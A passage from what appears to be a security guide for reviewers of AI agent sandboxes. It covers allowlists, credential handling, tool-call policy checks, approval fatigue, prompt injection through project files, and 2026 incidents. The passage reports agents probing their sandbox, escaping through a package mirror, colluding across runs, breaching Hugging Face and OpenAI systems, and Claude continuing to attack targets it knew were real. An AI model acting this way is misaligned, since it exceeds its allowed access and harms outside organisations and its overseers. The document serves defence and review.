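A run labelled "strict" has this protection only if the operator has turned it on, the run uses restricted credentials, and the whole set of evaluations is strict. The whole set matters because its tasks share one access token for the gateway. If an evaluator marks a single task as strict in an otherwise standard set, that task gets the stricter sandbox but keeps the provider's tools. METR's platform prints a warning in this case, but a later reviewer who sees only the configuration could miss it.

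By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This prevents an attacker from planting text on a page and having the agent read it minutes later, but the index may still contain malicious pages. Web search and network access for commands have separate settings, so turning one off does not turn off the other. In full-access mode, web search uses live results by default.

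### What strict rules cost

Agents need packages, documentation and sometimes data, and it is hard to know in advance which domains host them all. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". The allowlist on METR's platform accepts only exact names, so downloading from Hugging Face requires at least two hosts besides the obvious one. Each time a needed host is missing, the user is tempted to permit a whole domain or turn the restriction off.

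A proxy that inspects traffic also breaks some software. On METR's platform, programs that ignore the proxy setting, such as the remote-login tool ssh, can't reach named hosts. Browsers there can't open encrypted pages because they keep their own lists of trusted certificates. In the Nitro configuration that provides full internet access through a proxy, the proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination. A scan of another machine therefore shows every port as open, and a model that did a scanning task correctly would get a wrong answer.

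Evaluators may mistake a failure caused by the network rules for a weakness of the model. If someone forgets to list a host, METR's platform still starts the run normally, and the agent's connections to that host fail during the run. METR therefore advises evaluators to check what the sandbox is allowed to reach before they start.

Network rules can also make a task impossible, and an agent may respond by testing the rest of the sandbox's boundary. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, in an environment that blocked the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get internet access by attacking the package mirror. A reviewer who approves strict network rules should ask whether someone has completed the task under them.

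## Which credentials and permissions does the agent hold?

An agent in a perfectly isolated sandbox can still do serious harm if an outside service accepts its requests. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend at most $100 per payment but asks the payment service to charge $500. The network rules allow connections to that service, so the request goes through and the service charges the $500. The $100 limit is a business rule, which neither the kernel nor an ordinary network filter can enforce.

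The agent's power over a service depends on its credential and its permissions. The credential is a key, password or token that proves to the service who is calling, and the permissions are what the service lets that caller do. A reviewer has to consider both whether someone could steal the credential and how much harm the agent could do even if no one steals it.

### One request, with the secret outside or inside

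Suppose a coding agent needs to read a bug report on a website that requires a key. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, a program in the sandbox sends a request without the key to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the destination against its allowlist, logs the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the website. When the website returns the bug report, the proxy passes it back to the sandbox. This technique is called secret injection.

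The proxy can add a key only to a request it can read. Claude Code can send its own model requests to the proxy unencrypted, but most programs encrypt their requests to other services before the requests leave the sandbox. The operator can either have the proxy decrypt these requests or give the agent a separate tool. With a git tool, for example, the agent sends a command to a service outside the sandbox, and that service logs in to the remote repository.

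The simpler alternative is to store the key in the sandbox, in a file or an environment variable. The program then adds the key itself, so the operator needs no proxy. But other programs in the sandbox, including any malicious package the agent installs, can usually read the key too. If planted instructions cause the agent to send the key to an attacker, the attacker can use it from their own computer long after the sandbox is gone.

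Operators also put secrets in sandboxes by accident. Many projects have a settings file with database passwords, and tools for cloud services and package registries often save their tokens in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that read-only access is enough to expose such files and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs into the sandbox.

Secret injection, in which a proxy adds the key to the agent's requests, prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the authority that comes with it. The agent can still ask the service to delete the whole project, and the proxy will add the key to that request too. Misuse is still easier to contain than theft, because the agent can act only during the run and only through a proxy that logs its requests. A key that can create other keys removes this advantage, because the service may return a new key in a reply the agent can read.

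### Scope, lifetime and identity

A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits, so a narrow scope limits the damage that either a thief or the agent can do with it. A short lifetime mainly limits the damage from theft. A stolen credential that expires after an hour soon becomes useless to the thief, but an agent can misuse its credential within the first minute, for example by deleting a database.

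Many services offer only a few broad scopes, so an operator may need to add finer limits. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport (OAP), a specification for checking an agent's tool calls, sets such limits in a signed document that lists what the agent may do. The sample passport allows a research agent to fetch web pages, read files and make payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The format is precise, but a reviewer might well ask why a research agent needs to spend that much.

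The identity an agent runs under determines whether anyone can later tell who did what. Coding agents on a developer's machine usually run with the developer's privileges, so a log may not distinguish the developer's actions from the agent's. NVIDIA recommends running the agent's tools under a separate user account where possible. If each run has its own credential, the operator can trace a request to that run and cut off its access without stopping the others. Neither is possible with a shared credential, such as the one OpenAI's agents used for the package mirror.

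Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey are mainly about identity. One extends existing login standards so that a service can trace an agent's request to the person who authorised it. The other shows formally that if one agent in a chain of delegation cannot be verified, nobody can rely on the verification of the agents after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks the end user's identity with every message, on a different machine from the agent's. Checking the user is useful when several people share an agent, because a credential that identifies only the agent gives them all the same permissions.

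### Authority that outlives its purpose

Even a short-lived credential can last longer than the agent needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with one file and its tests, then needs to edit a second file, but only until the tests pass. An ordinary allowlist would leave the second file accessible for the rest of the run, and Santos-Grueiro calls this leftover access lingering authority.

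His system, PORTICO, ties access to the subtask. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the initial files, any further access the agent may request, and the events that end that access. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted kind of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's tools and rejects attempts to reuse it. The agent can't change when access ends by claiming to have finished or to need more time, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

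Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a language model was told to reuse access that had ended, and again PORTICO refused and the other version allowed it. These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

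Withdrawing access can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. On a set of coding tasks, many of which needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. A stricter version that granted no extra access completed 21%. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts had ended access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

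PORTICO can't make an agent forget what it has already read. If an agent reads a password in a file, it still has the password after losing access to the file.

### Three ways to limit actions

An agent may still attempt actions that its credentials allow but the operator wants to stop. Operators mostly use three methods to block such actions, often in combination.

| Method | What it examines | Where it works best | Main weakness |
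|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden commands | The text of the command | Known mistakes by an honest agent | A different command can have the same effect |
| Rules checked before each tool call | The tool, its parameters and the agent's permissions | Actions with clear parameters, such as an amount and a recipient | Unwanted actions can still satisfy the rules |
| Human approval | Whatever the prompt shows | Rare actions that nobody can undo | People stop reading, or can't tell what the action will do |

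In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how such limits fail in practice. They collected the 290 misuse reports that Rashidi cites, covering 13 harnesses from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating harm. Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused damage that nobody could fully repair.

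Harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, model errors to 168, and problems with the user's review to 105. Many reports fell into more than one group. These numbers are useful as a record of which protections failed, but they are not accident rates, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong, and most of the reports came from GitHub pages where developers report faults.

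Lists of forbidden commands failed predictably. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but not its effect on files. In another 77, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could bypass those restrictions through the shell. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. NVIDIA regards such lists as a possible backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured, since restrictions enforced by the operating system should make them redundant.

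### Rules checked before each tool call

With OAP, the harness submits each tool call to a policy engine before running it. The engine is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. It checks that the agent's passport is active and includes the necessary capability, such as making payments, and compares the details of the call, such as the amount and the recipient, with the limits. The engine refuses the call if any check fails or if it can't find a policy for that capability. Planted text may cause the model to request a payment, but it can't change the limits. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

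Uchibeke reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, a permissive policy let the agent pay anyone, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which had a strict policy, all 879 attempts failed and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

The strict policy, however, gave the agent no permission to make payments, so it would have refused an honest customer too. The policy engine ran at both levels, so the figures compare two policies rather than an agent with and without the check. Contestants chose which levels to attempt, and the contest covered only banking. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

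In a later, more informative experiment, *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated bank. At the three middle levels, the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients. Without the check, it paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, it paid a forbidden recipient in none of 69,297 runs and made a permitted payment in 25,370.

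The check can therefore stop forbidden payments without stopping every payment. But in this test it reduced the rate from 0.18% to zero, a much smaller improvement than the contest figures suggest. The zero is also less certain than the number of runs implies, because many runs replayed attacks from the same contest session. Uchibeke puts the upper bound at 0.38% per session.

The attacker's false claim that the recipient had already passed verification led to 111 of the 140 forbidden payments. Seven of the models made payments because of it. The claim did not affect the policy engine, which compared the recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

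The permitted payments also followed messages from contestants trying to attack the bank, and Uchibeke did not judge whether any of those payments were legitimate. The policy restricted who could receive money but did not check whether the bank owed it to them. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could still profit by persuading the agent to pay a false invoice. The experiment included no honest requests, so it can't show how often the policy would block a legitimate payment.

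*aiAuthZ* identifies two limits of such checks. First, several permitted calls can add up to an unwanted outcome, such as a large theft made up of small payments. Uchibeke's draft of the next OAP version keeps running totals to catch this. Second, an attacker who takes over the harness can skip the check.

An agent that has the key may not need to take over the harness. NVIDIA points out that a check on tool calls cannot monitor what a program does after it starts, so a script could use the key to contact the payment service directly. Secret injection can prevent this bypass if the operator keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it only to requests that have passed the check.

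### Human approval and its limits

A person can make judgments that no fixed rule covers, such as whether she wanted a particular file deleted. Requiring her approval is therefore one of the few controls that can stop an overeager agent from misusing access it legitimately has. It works only if she reads the request and understands what will happen if she approves it.

Zhong and colleagues found problems with both conditions. In 80 reports, the agent was acting with automatic approval. Users accepted this risk to avoid approval fatigue, since they might otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

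Many harnesses try to reduce permission prompts by offering not to ask again. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Codex wanted to change one word in one file and offered to approve the editing command permanently, which would have let the command edit other files too. NVIDIA's objection to permanently approving network destinations extends to every exception to the isolation rules.

Asking for approval every time would make approval fatigue worse, so NVIDIA also recommends asking the user to make fewer decisions. The agent can change most files in the project folder without asking. For files elsewhere, NVIDIA recommends an allowlist and a company-wide blocklist, as it does for the network, and the user decides only the remaining cases. The agent may never change its own configuration files, even with approval, so the user has to edit them by hand.

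Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and having the user review the result. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, it also shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The user's answer applies to that file or folder, whichever command the agent uses.

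In tests with YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was almost the same. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox.

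A program, not a person, answered the prompts in these tests, and it chose "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results show that YoloFS can reduce the number of questions, but not that people answer the remaining ones more carefully or would have spotted the damage in the three tasks. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't hold back a payment or undo a change to a database on another company's servers. Those actions still need a decision beforehand.

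### When the policy is wrong

All these controls depend on someone deciding correctly what the agent may do. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumes an honest policy author who makes no mistakes, and that no paper measures how often authors get a policy wrong. Rashidi suspects that these errors cause at least as much risk as enforcement failures, citing the fragile lists of forbidden commands as evidence. That evidence is weak, because even a careful author would struggle to list every dangerous command.

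Santos-Grueiro examined what happens when a PORTICO contract is wrong. A contract that grants too little prevents the agent from finishing legitimate work, and one that grants too much gives it unnecessary access from the start. If the contract allows the agent to request the wrong file, PORTICO grants the request. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different people would write the same one. Uchibeke's claim of zero forbidden payments likewise applies only when the policy is configured correctly.

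Policies can also become wrong after approval. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A test that only checked whether the protection blocked deletions would have passed. The policy also needed a way to permit legitimate deletions. Testing whether the agent could remove duplicates with the protection on would have revealed this before the user had a reason to turn it off.

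## What leaves the sandbox, and what remains after a run?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still cause harm later, when another program uses a file the agent wrote. A coding agent needs write access to the project folder to change the code. But that folder usually also holds instructions for other programs, such as how to build the project or what to start when someone opens it. The user's editor, build tools and version-control program (which records changes to the project) read those instructions outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions.

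### How a permitted file becomes a command

An attack of this kind takes the following route:

> planted text → agent inside the sandbox → file in the project folder → editor outside the sandbox → command with the user's permissions

For example, an attacker plants text in a README file that gets the agent to change one of the project's settings files. The sandbox allows the change because the file is in the project folder. Later the editor loads the file as if the user had written it, and runs a command it contains. The attacker's command is now running on the host, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent, even though the agent made no forbidden system call and exploited no kernel flaw. The agent's process is still isolated, but the sandbox doesn't cover the programs that act on the agent's files.

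A stronger sandbox doesn't solve this problem. If a microVM shares the project folder with the host, the editor still loads the same file. Lampson's transitivity rule might not cover the problem either, because it concerns programs that a confined program calls, and the agent never calls the editor. The problem can also arise without an attacker, since an overeager agent could add a destructive step to a build script that the user might run later.

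An escape test on an otherwise empty server would find nothing wrong, because no editor is open there to load the file. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that testers should follow an agent's output and find out which processes trust or execute it. He wants the security boundary to include every system that can receive, trust or act on that output. In a software company that could mean nearly every system, so reviewers will have to start with the programs that act on files automatically.

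### Pillar's seven findings

In July 2026, Pillar published seven findings about Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and two of Google's coding agents, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox, because it only had to write something that trusted software outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

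| Product | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a program in the project that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | The version-control integration acted on settings that the sandbox's file rules did not cover | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project started commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written into the project's settings | Google lowered the severity and did not patch it |
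| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything it did not expressly forbid, and the list had a gap | Google lowered the severity and did not patch it |
| Codex | The harness approved a command because its name suggested that it only read data | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | A privileged service on the user's machine did work that the sandbox denied the agent | Each vendor responded differently |

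The first four findings follow the route in the diagram. The fifth and sixth are failures of lists, and lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. In the last finding, the privileged service was the host's Docker engine, which Docker's own sandbox product prevents the agent from reaching.

Cohen and colleagues list this last finding as fixed, but Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* reports that the vendors responded differently. Cursor's developers rated it as high severity and released a fix. OpenAI paid a bounty but classified the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It reasoned that the agent can contact the service only if the user's settings explicitly allow it. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation already described the risk.

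OpenAI's argument is a reasonable defence of the default settings, but it doesn't help a developer who has allowed the connection, perhaps because the project needs Docker, and still believes the agent can write only in the project folder.

Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity findings because an attacker would have to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a project with planted instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day. Pillar sells software that monitors such handovers, so it benefits if customers worry about them. Its reply is still persuasive, because a threat model that includes prompt injection already assumes that the agent will read a hostile project. Google's reason makes sense only for users who open only their own code.

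Vendors also disagreed about a flaw that the security company Wiz named GhostApproval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the flaw affected six coding assistants. A hostile project could contain a harmless-looking file name that pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, so a user who approved an edit to the harmless-looking file let the agent change the sensitive one. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

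Anthropic's position is hard to defend given the facts Wiz reported. Claude had recognised in its reasoning that the file was its own settings file, but the approval prompt showed only an innocent-looking file name, so the user never approved the edit that took place. Current versions of Claude Code work out which file a name refers to, so users now have the protection however Anthropic classifies the flaw. In another product, Windsurf, the agent changed the file before the buttons for accepting or rejecting the change appeared, so rejecting it could only undo an edit that might already have had an effect.

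Because of these disagreements, a reviewer who searches the CVE catalogue for known weaknesses will not find reports that the vendor closed as informational or as documented behaviour. The reviewer has to ask the vendor about those reports separately, and check whether the conditions the vendor considered unlikely are normal in the reviewer's own organisation.

### Output that goes to the next stage

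Companies also run agents in automated workflows, where one stage passes its output to the next without a person in between. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such workflows in the code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the article's example, an agent reads a stranger's bug report, runs the commands it suggests, and posts the results in the public discussion. The harness approves the commands because they look safe and publishes the output by default. Together, these two decisions can expose a secret even though neither is obviously wrong.

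Meged got secrets out of Anthropic's workflow in this general way. Anthropic fixed what he reported, and he returned with new variants over several rounds. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing a file or leaving a log entry, so an allowlist and a file rule would have had nothing to block. Meged thinks that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages vendors to treat every finding as an isolated bug, even when the same design weakness keeps producing new ones. He prefers how Google handled a flaw in Gemini CLI, where the harness had failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured. Google announced the fix as an update to the trust model.

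With Codex, the problem arose when several stages shared a workspace and a later stage treated what an earlier one had written as trusted context. Codex protects a list of paths, but someone had to guess in advance which files would matter.

Each handover between stages is therefore a trust boundary, even if all the stages run in the same sandbox. The safest arrangement is to give no secrets to the stage that reads strangers' text, and to let it pass on only a narrow result that ordinary code can check, such as a category for the bug report. This limits what the workflow can do. If the next stage needs a free-form summary or a proposed code change, that output can carry planted instructions, so that stage should have only the permissions its operator would give to the stranger.

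### Protecting configuration inside the project

Rules that only separate the project folder from the rest of the machine don't adequately protect the files that control the agent, because some of those files can be in the project folder. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. A project's local settings may also determine which commands the agent can run without asking. An agent that can edit these files can loosen its own restrictions or have its code run on the host.

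Files of standing instructions need the same protection, even though they contain only text. An attacker who gets a sentence into one can influence every later session. The change can also spread through the shared repository to every colleague who copies the project.

Cohen and colleagues would accept explicit approval when an agent changes automation that runs on the host. For the harness's own settings, which an agent rarely needs to edit, NVIDIA's rule that only the user may edit configuration files is safer, because an approval prompt can mislead the user, as GhostApproval shows. But the rule would be impractical to apply to every file that can start a program, because users often ask an agent to write a build script. For those files, Cohen and colleagues also suggest running the script under the same restrictions as the agent, so that a hostile script could do no more than the agent's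 own commands.

Whether an edit is blocked also depends on which part of the agent makes it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Even if the operating system stops a shell command from changing a settings file, the editing tool may still be able to change it, subject only to the harness's permission rules. A hook altered this way would run with the user's full permissions.

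Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime, still in beta, that encloses the whole Claude Code process. By default, it blocks changes to several dangerous files at the top level of the project, including version-control hooks, MCP settings and shell startup files. On macOS it checks every write as it happens, so it also protects these files in projects that the agent creates or copies into subfolders during the session. On Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, after a shallow search of the subfolders, so anything the session creates later is unprotected.

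The user has to close another gap in the runtime. Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration folder, and some files there define hooks, permission rules and MCP servers. Unless the user blocks those files individually, a sandboxed session can write settings that take effect without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic also tells users to install the runtime outside every folder that the session can write to, because otherwise the agent could replace the program that confines it.

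### Before the user trusts the project

Protecting files from the agent doesn't help if the project was malicious to begin with. Both Claude Code flaws that let a project act before the user had decided to trust it worked through the project's own settings. Check Point, the security company that reported them, argues that such settings are now part of the execution layer, so opening a stranger's project can be as risky as running its code.

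Starting Claude Code in the hostile project's folder was enough for the project's code to run, according to MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025). Rashidi compares this flaw to a race, because the code could run before the check that was supposed to authorise it. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw that could leak the user's API key, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026).

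Assessments of the API key flaw differ. GitHub scored it 5.3 out of 10, which counts as medium, while Rashidi gives it 7.5 and Check Point calls both flaws critical. GitHub assumes that little information is lost directly, while Check Point considers what a thief could do with the key. Anthropic lets several keys share one store of project files, so a thief could use one developer's key to read, change or delete the whole team's files and to run up charges. A company that gives each developer a separate key with a low spending limit and no shared files would lose less if a key were stolen.

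Anthropic's fixes strengthened the trust prompts, stopped external tools from starting before the user approves them, and blocked requests to its API until the user confirms trust. In any coding agent, the harness should wait for the user's decision before applying any project setting that can start a program or choose where data goes.

Even when a prompt works perfectly, most users can't make the judgement it requires, because they have to answer before examining the project. A user who is unsure can open the project in a sandbox that holds no credentials and shares no folders with the host. If the project turns out to be hostile, the sandbox contains little to steal, and the user can delete it.

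### What a run leaves behind

NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifecycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets don't accumulate in it. Several kinds of leftovers can affect a later run or outlast the sandbox.

| Leftover | How it can cause harm later | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Project files and settings | The next session or a program on the host acts on them | Review the changes before opening the project outside the sandbox |
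| Caches of packages and build results | A later build uses a tampered copy without downloading it again | Give each run its own cache, or one it cannot write to |
| Stored secrets | A later session finds a token in a settings file, log or command history | Delete the copies and revoke the token |
| Snapshots | Restoring one brings back the secrets and tampering it contains | Take it before the agent reads untrusted content, and set an expiry date |
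| Plugins and skills | An update changes their code between sessions | Check the installed code against the reviewed version |
| Data in shared services | Another run reads or executes it after the sandbox is gone | Record what each run creates there, and remove it |

Operators also use snapshots, which are saved copies of the sandbox's state, to undo damage. Rashidi's survey includes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the previous state and can save or restore a sandbox in a few milliseconds. At that speed, an operator could take a snapshot before every command. Another system in the survey groups an agent's actions into units that either finish completely or are fully rolled back, and its developers report that every rollback in their own tests succeeded. Both systems can restore only what is inside the sandbox, so they cannot recall a message, cancel a payment, or undo the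 effects of a file that the editor has already run on the host.

Plugins are easy to overlook because the user installed them deliberately, perhaps months ago. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI update plugins. Users can pin a plugin to a version that someone has reviewed, but none of the four agents checked that the code it fetched was that version. An attacker who controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a user could receive the substitute without doing anything.

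Researchers at AIR, who found the flaw, had earlier identified 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers. They estimate that these skills reached 134,000 agents. The assumption that attackers can gain control of a plugin's source is therefore realistic. The main form of the attack does not work for plugins whose code is on GitHub, but some other hosts allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their agents. When the article appeared in September 2026, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI without a fix.

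Data in shared services is the hardest leftover to find, because it isn't on the machine that the operator cleans. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on the package mirror, and deleting their sandboxes would not have deleted the notes.

### Disposable and persistent sandboxes

The simplest way to clean a sandbox is to delete it when the task ends and start the next task in a new one. Each of these disposable sandboxes is built from a known image, a stored template of the files and programs the task needs. Deletion removes hidden programs and altered settings even if nobody noticed them, so an attacker has to succeed again in the next run. Tasks start more slowly, because the agent may have to download packages and rebuild the project each time. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the operator has to store the logs elsewhere first.

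A persistent sandbox suits work that continues for days, since the agent can return to its half-finished files and running programs. But it also keeps any harmful changes from earlier sessions. Each new web page or package is another possible source of compromise, and after fifty sessions an investigator may be unable to tell which one planted a suspicious file. Using a separate sandbox for each project at least prevents a hostile project from affecting the others. Replacing the sandbox on a schedule limits how long a hidden change can survive, provided that the operator rebuilds it from the original image, because a later snapshot may already contain the change.

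Many systems combine the two. A container may last for one task, while the project folder, which belongs to the host, remains and holds files that an editor will load. Anthropic tells users that after an unattended run they should review the folders they left writable and, on Linux, anything else the session created.

Operators can keep the agent's work and discard the environment if the agent works on a copy of the project and only a list of its changes leaves the sandbox. An ordinary program can reject changes to hooks, MCP settings and other protected files, and a person can review the remaining changes before anything on the host opens them. This takes more effort than sharing the project folder with the sandbox, and a subtle flaw in the code may still get past the reviewer. The operator also has to revoke the run's credentials, in case someone has copied them.

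## What did the incidents of 2026 show about reviewers' assumptions?

In 2026, agents in tests and training runs attacked real organisations and people. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI published detailed accounts of their own cases, and each had relied on a different assumption. OpenAI expected a boundary to hold, but its agents overcame it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that were connected to the internet when everyone involved believed they were not. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a network that evaluators had deliberately opened so that agents could download tools.

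| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | Agents could not turn an approved service into an internet connection | The test environment was offline | Agents would use the open internet only to get tools |
| Result | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and OpenAI's own research systems | Agents entered the systems of three organisations | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known harm |
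| How it came to light | A security alert, 11 days after agents had reached the internet | A review of old transcripts, about three months after the earliest case | A security alert, up to three days after the first action |

All three were running cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The model usually has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

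### OpenAI: a boundary that the agents overcame

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation tests whether a model can exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The network controls, which included the package mirror, addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and activity that nobody could trace to a particular model.

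The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the mirror. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but those tests could not show how the sandbox would hold up against undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI also assumed that agents on different tasks would work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who assesses one sandbox at a time assumes an attacker that knows only what one agent can learn in one run. In this case, an agent could start from what hundreds of others had already found.

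The agents' motive would have been hard to predict from a list of valuable assets. Many of them already had the correct flag but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Some were still attacking Hugging Face days later because of this belief, though OpenAI says the attacks did not improve their scores.

Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer who had earlier developed the arrakis sandbox, described part of the danger in a public talk on 1 July, nearly three weeks before the company disclosed the attack. He said that a model might try to take over its machine out of excessive helpfulness, and he recommended microVMs over containers and gVisor for this reason. The Stack concluded in July that the sandboxes' design had not been the problem, since the agents got out through the mirror.

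OpenAI's later report casts doubt on that conclusion. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The network controls still blocked one agent from reaching the internet until it found a way through the mirror. After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment, so some had presumably been running without them.

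### The signs that OpenAI saw

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the mirror, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the incident in July did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
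| 4–5 July | The mirror failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the known flaw; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to the mirror's accounts | OpenAI stopped active ExploitGym runs and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the break-in |

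The alert of 27 June matters most because detection had worked. Responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. Staff let the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so an attack on the wrong system can look like part of the test.

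In early July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it, but the agents were back on the internet a day after evaluations resumed. The model that drove the attack had been in training while agents could still use the first message board and the unauthorised internet access. OpenAI believes that training had reinforced such behaviour, which repairing the server could not undo.

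OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The alert of 19 July came only because agents were also attacking OpenAI's research systems. By then the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

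OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how serious its mistake was. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". "Should have" fits the facts better, because OpenAI had enough information on 27 June to stop the run.

### Anthropic: a connection that nobody checked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such evaluations. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

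Claude mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and used no unknown flaw. Trying one connection from inside the sandbox before the first run would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic lists this check, real-time monitoring and a more thorough reading of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The false statement in the prompt made matters worse, because it gave Claude a reason to regard real companies as part of the exercise. The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs to the contrary:

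- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued anyway.
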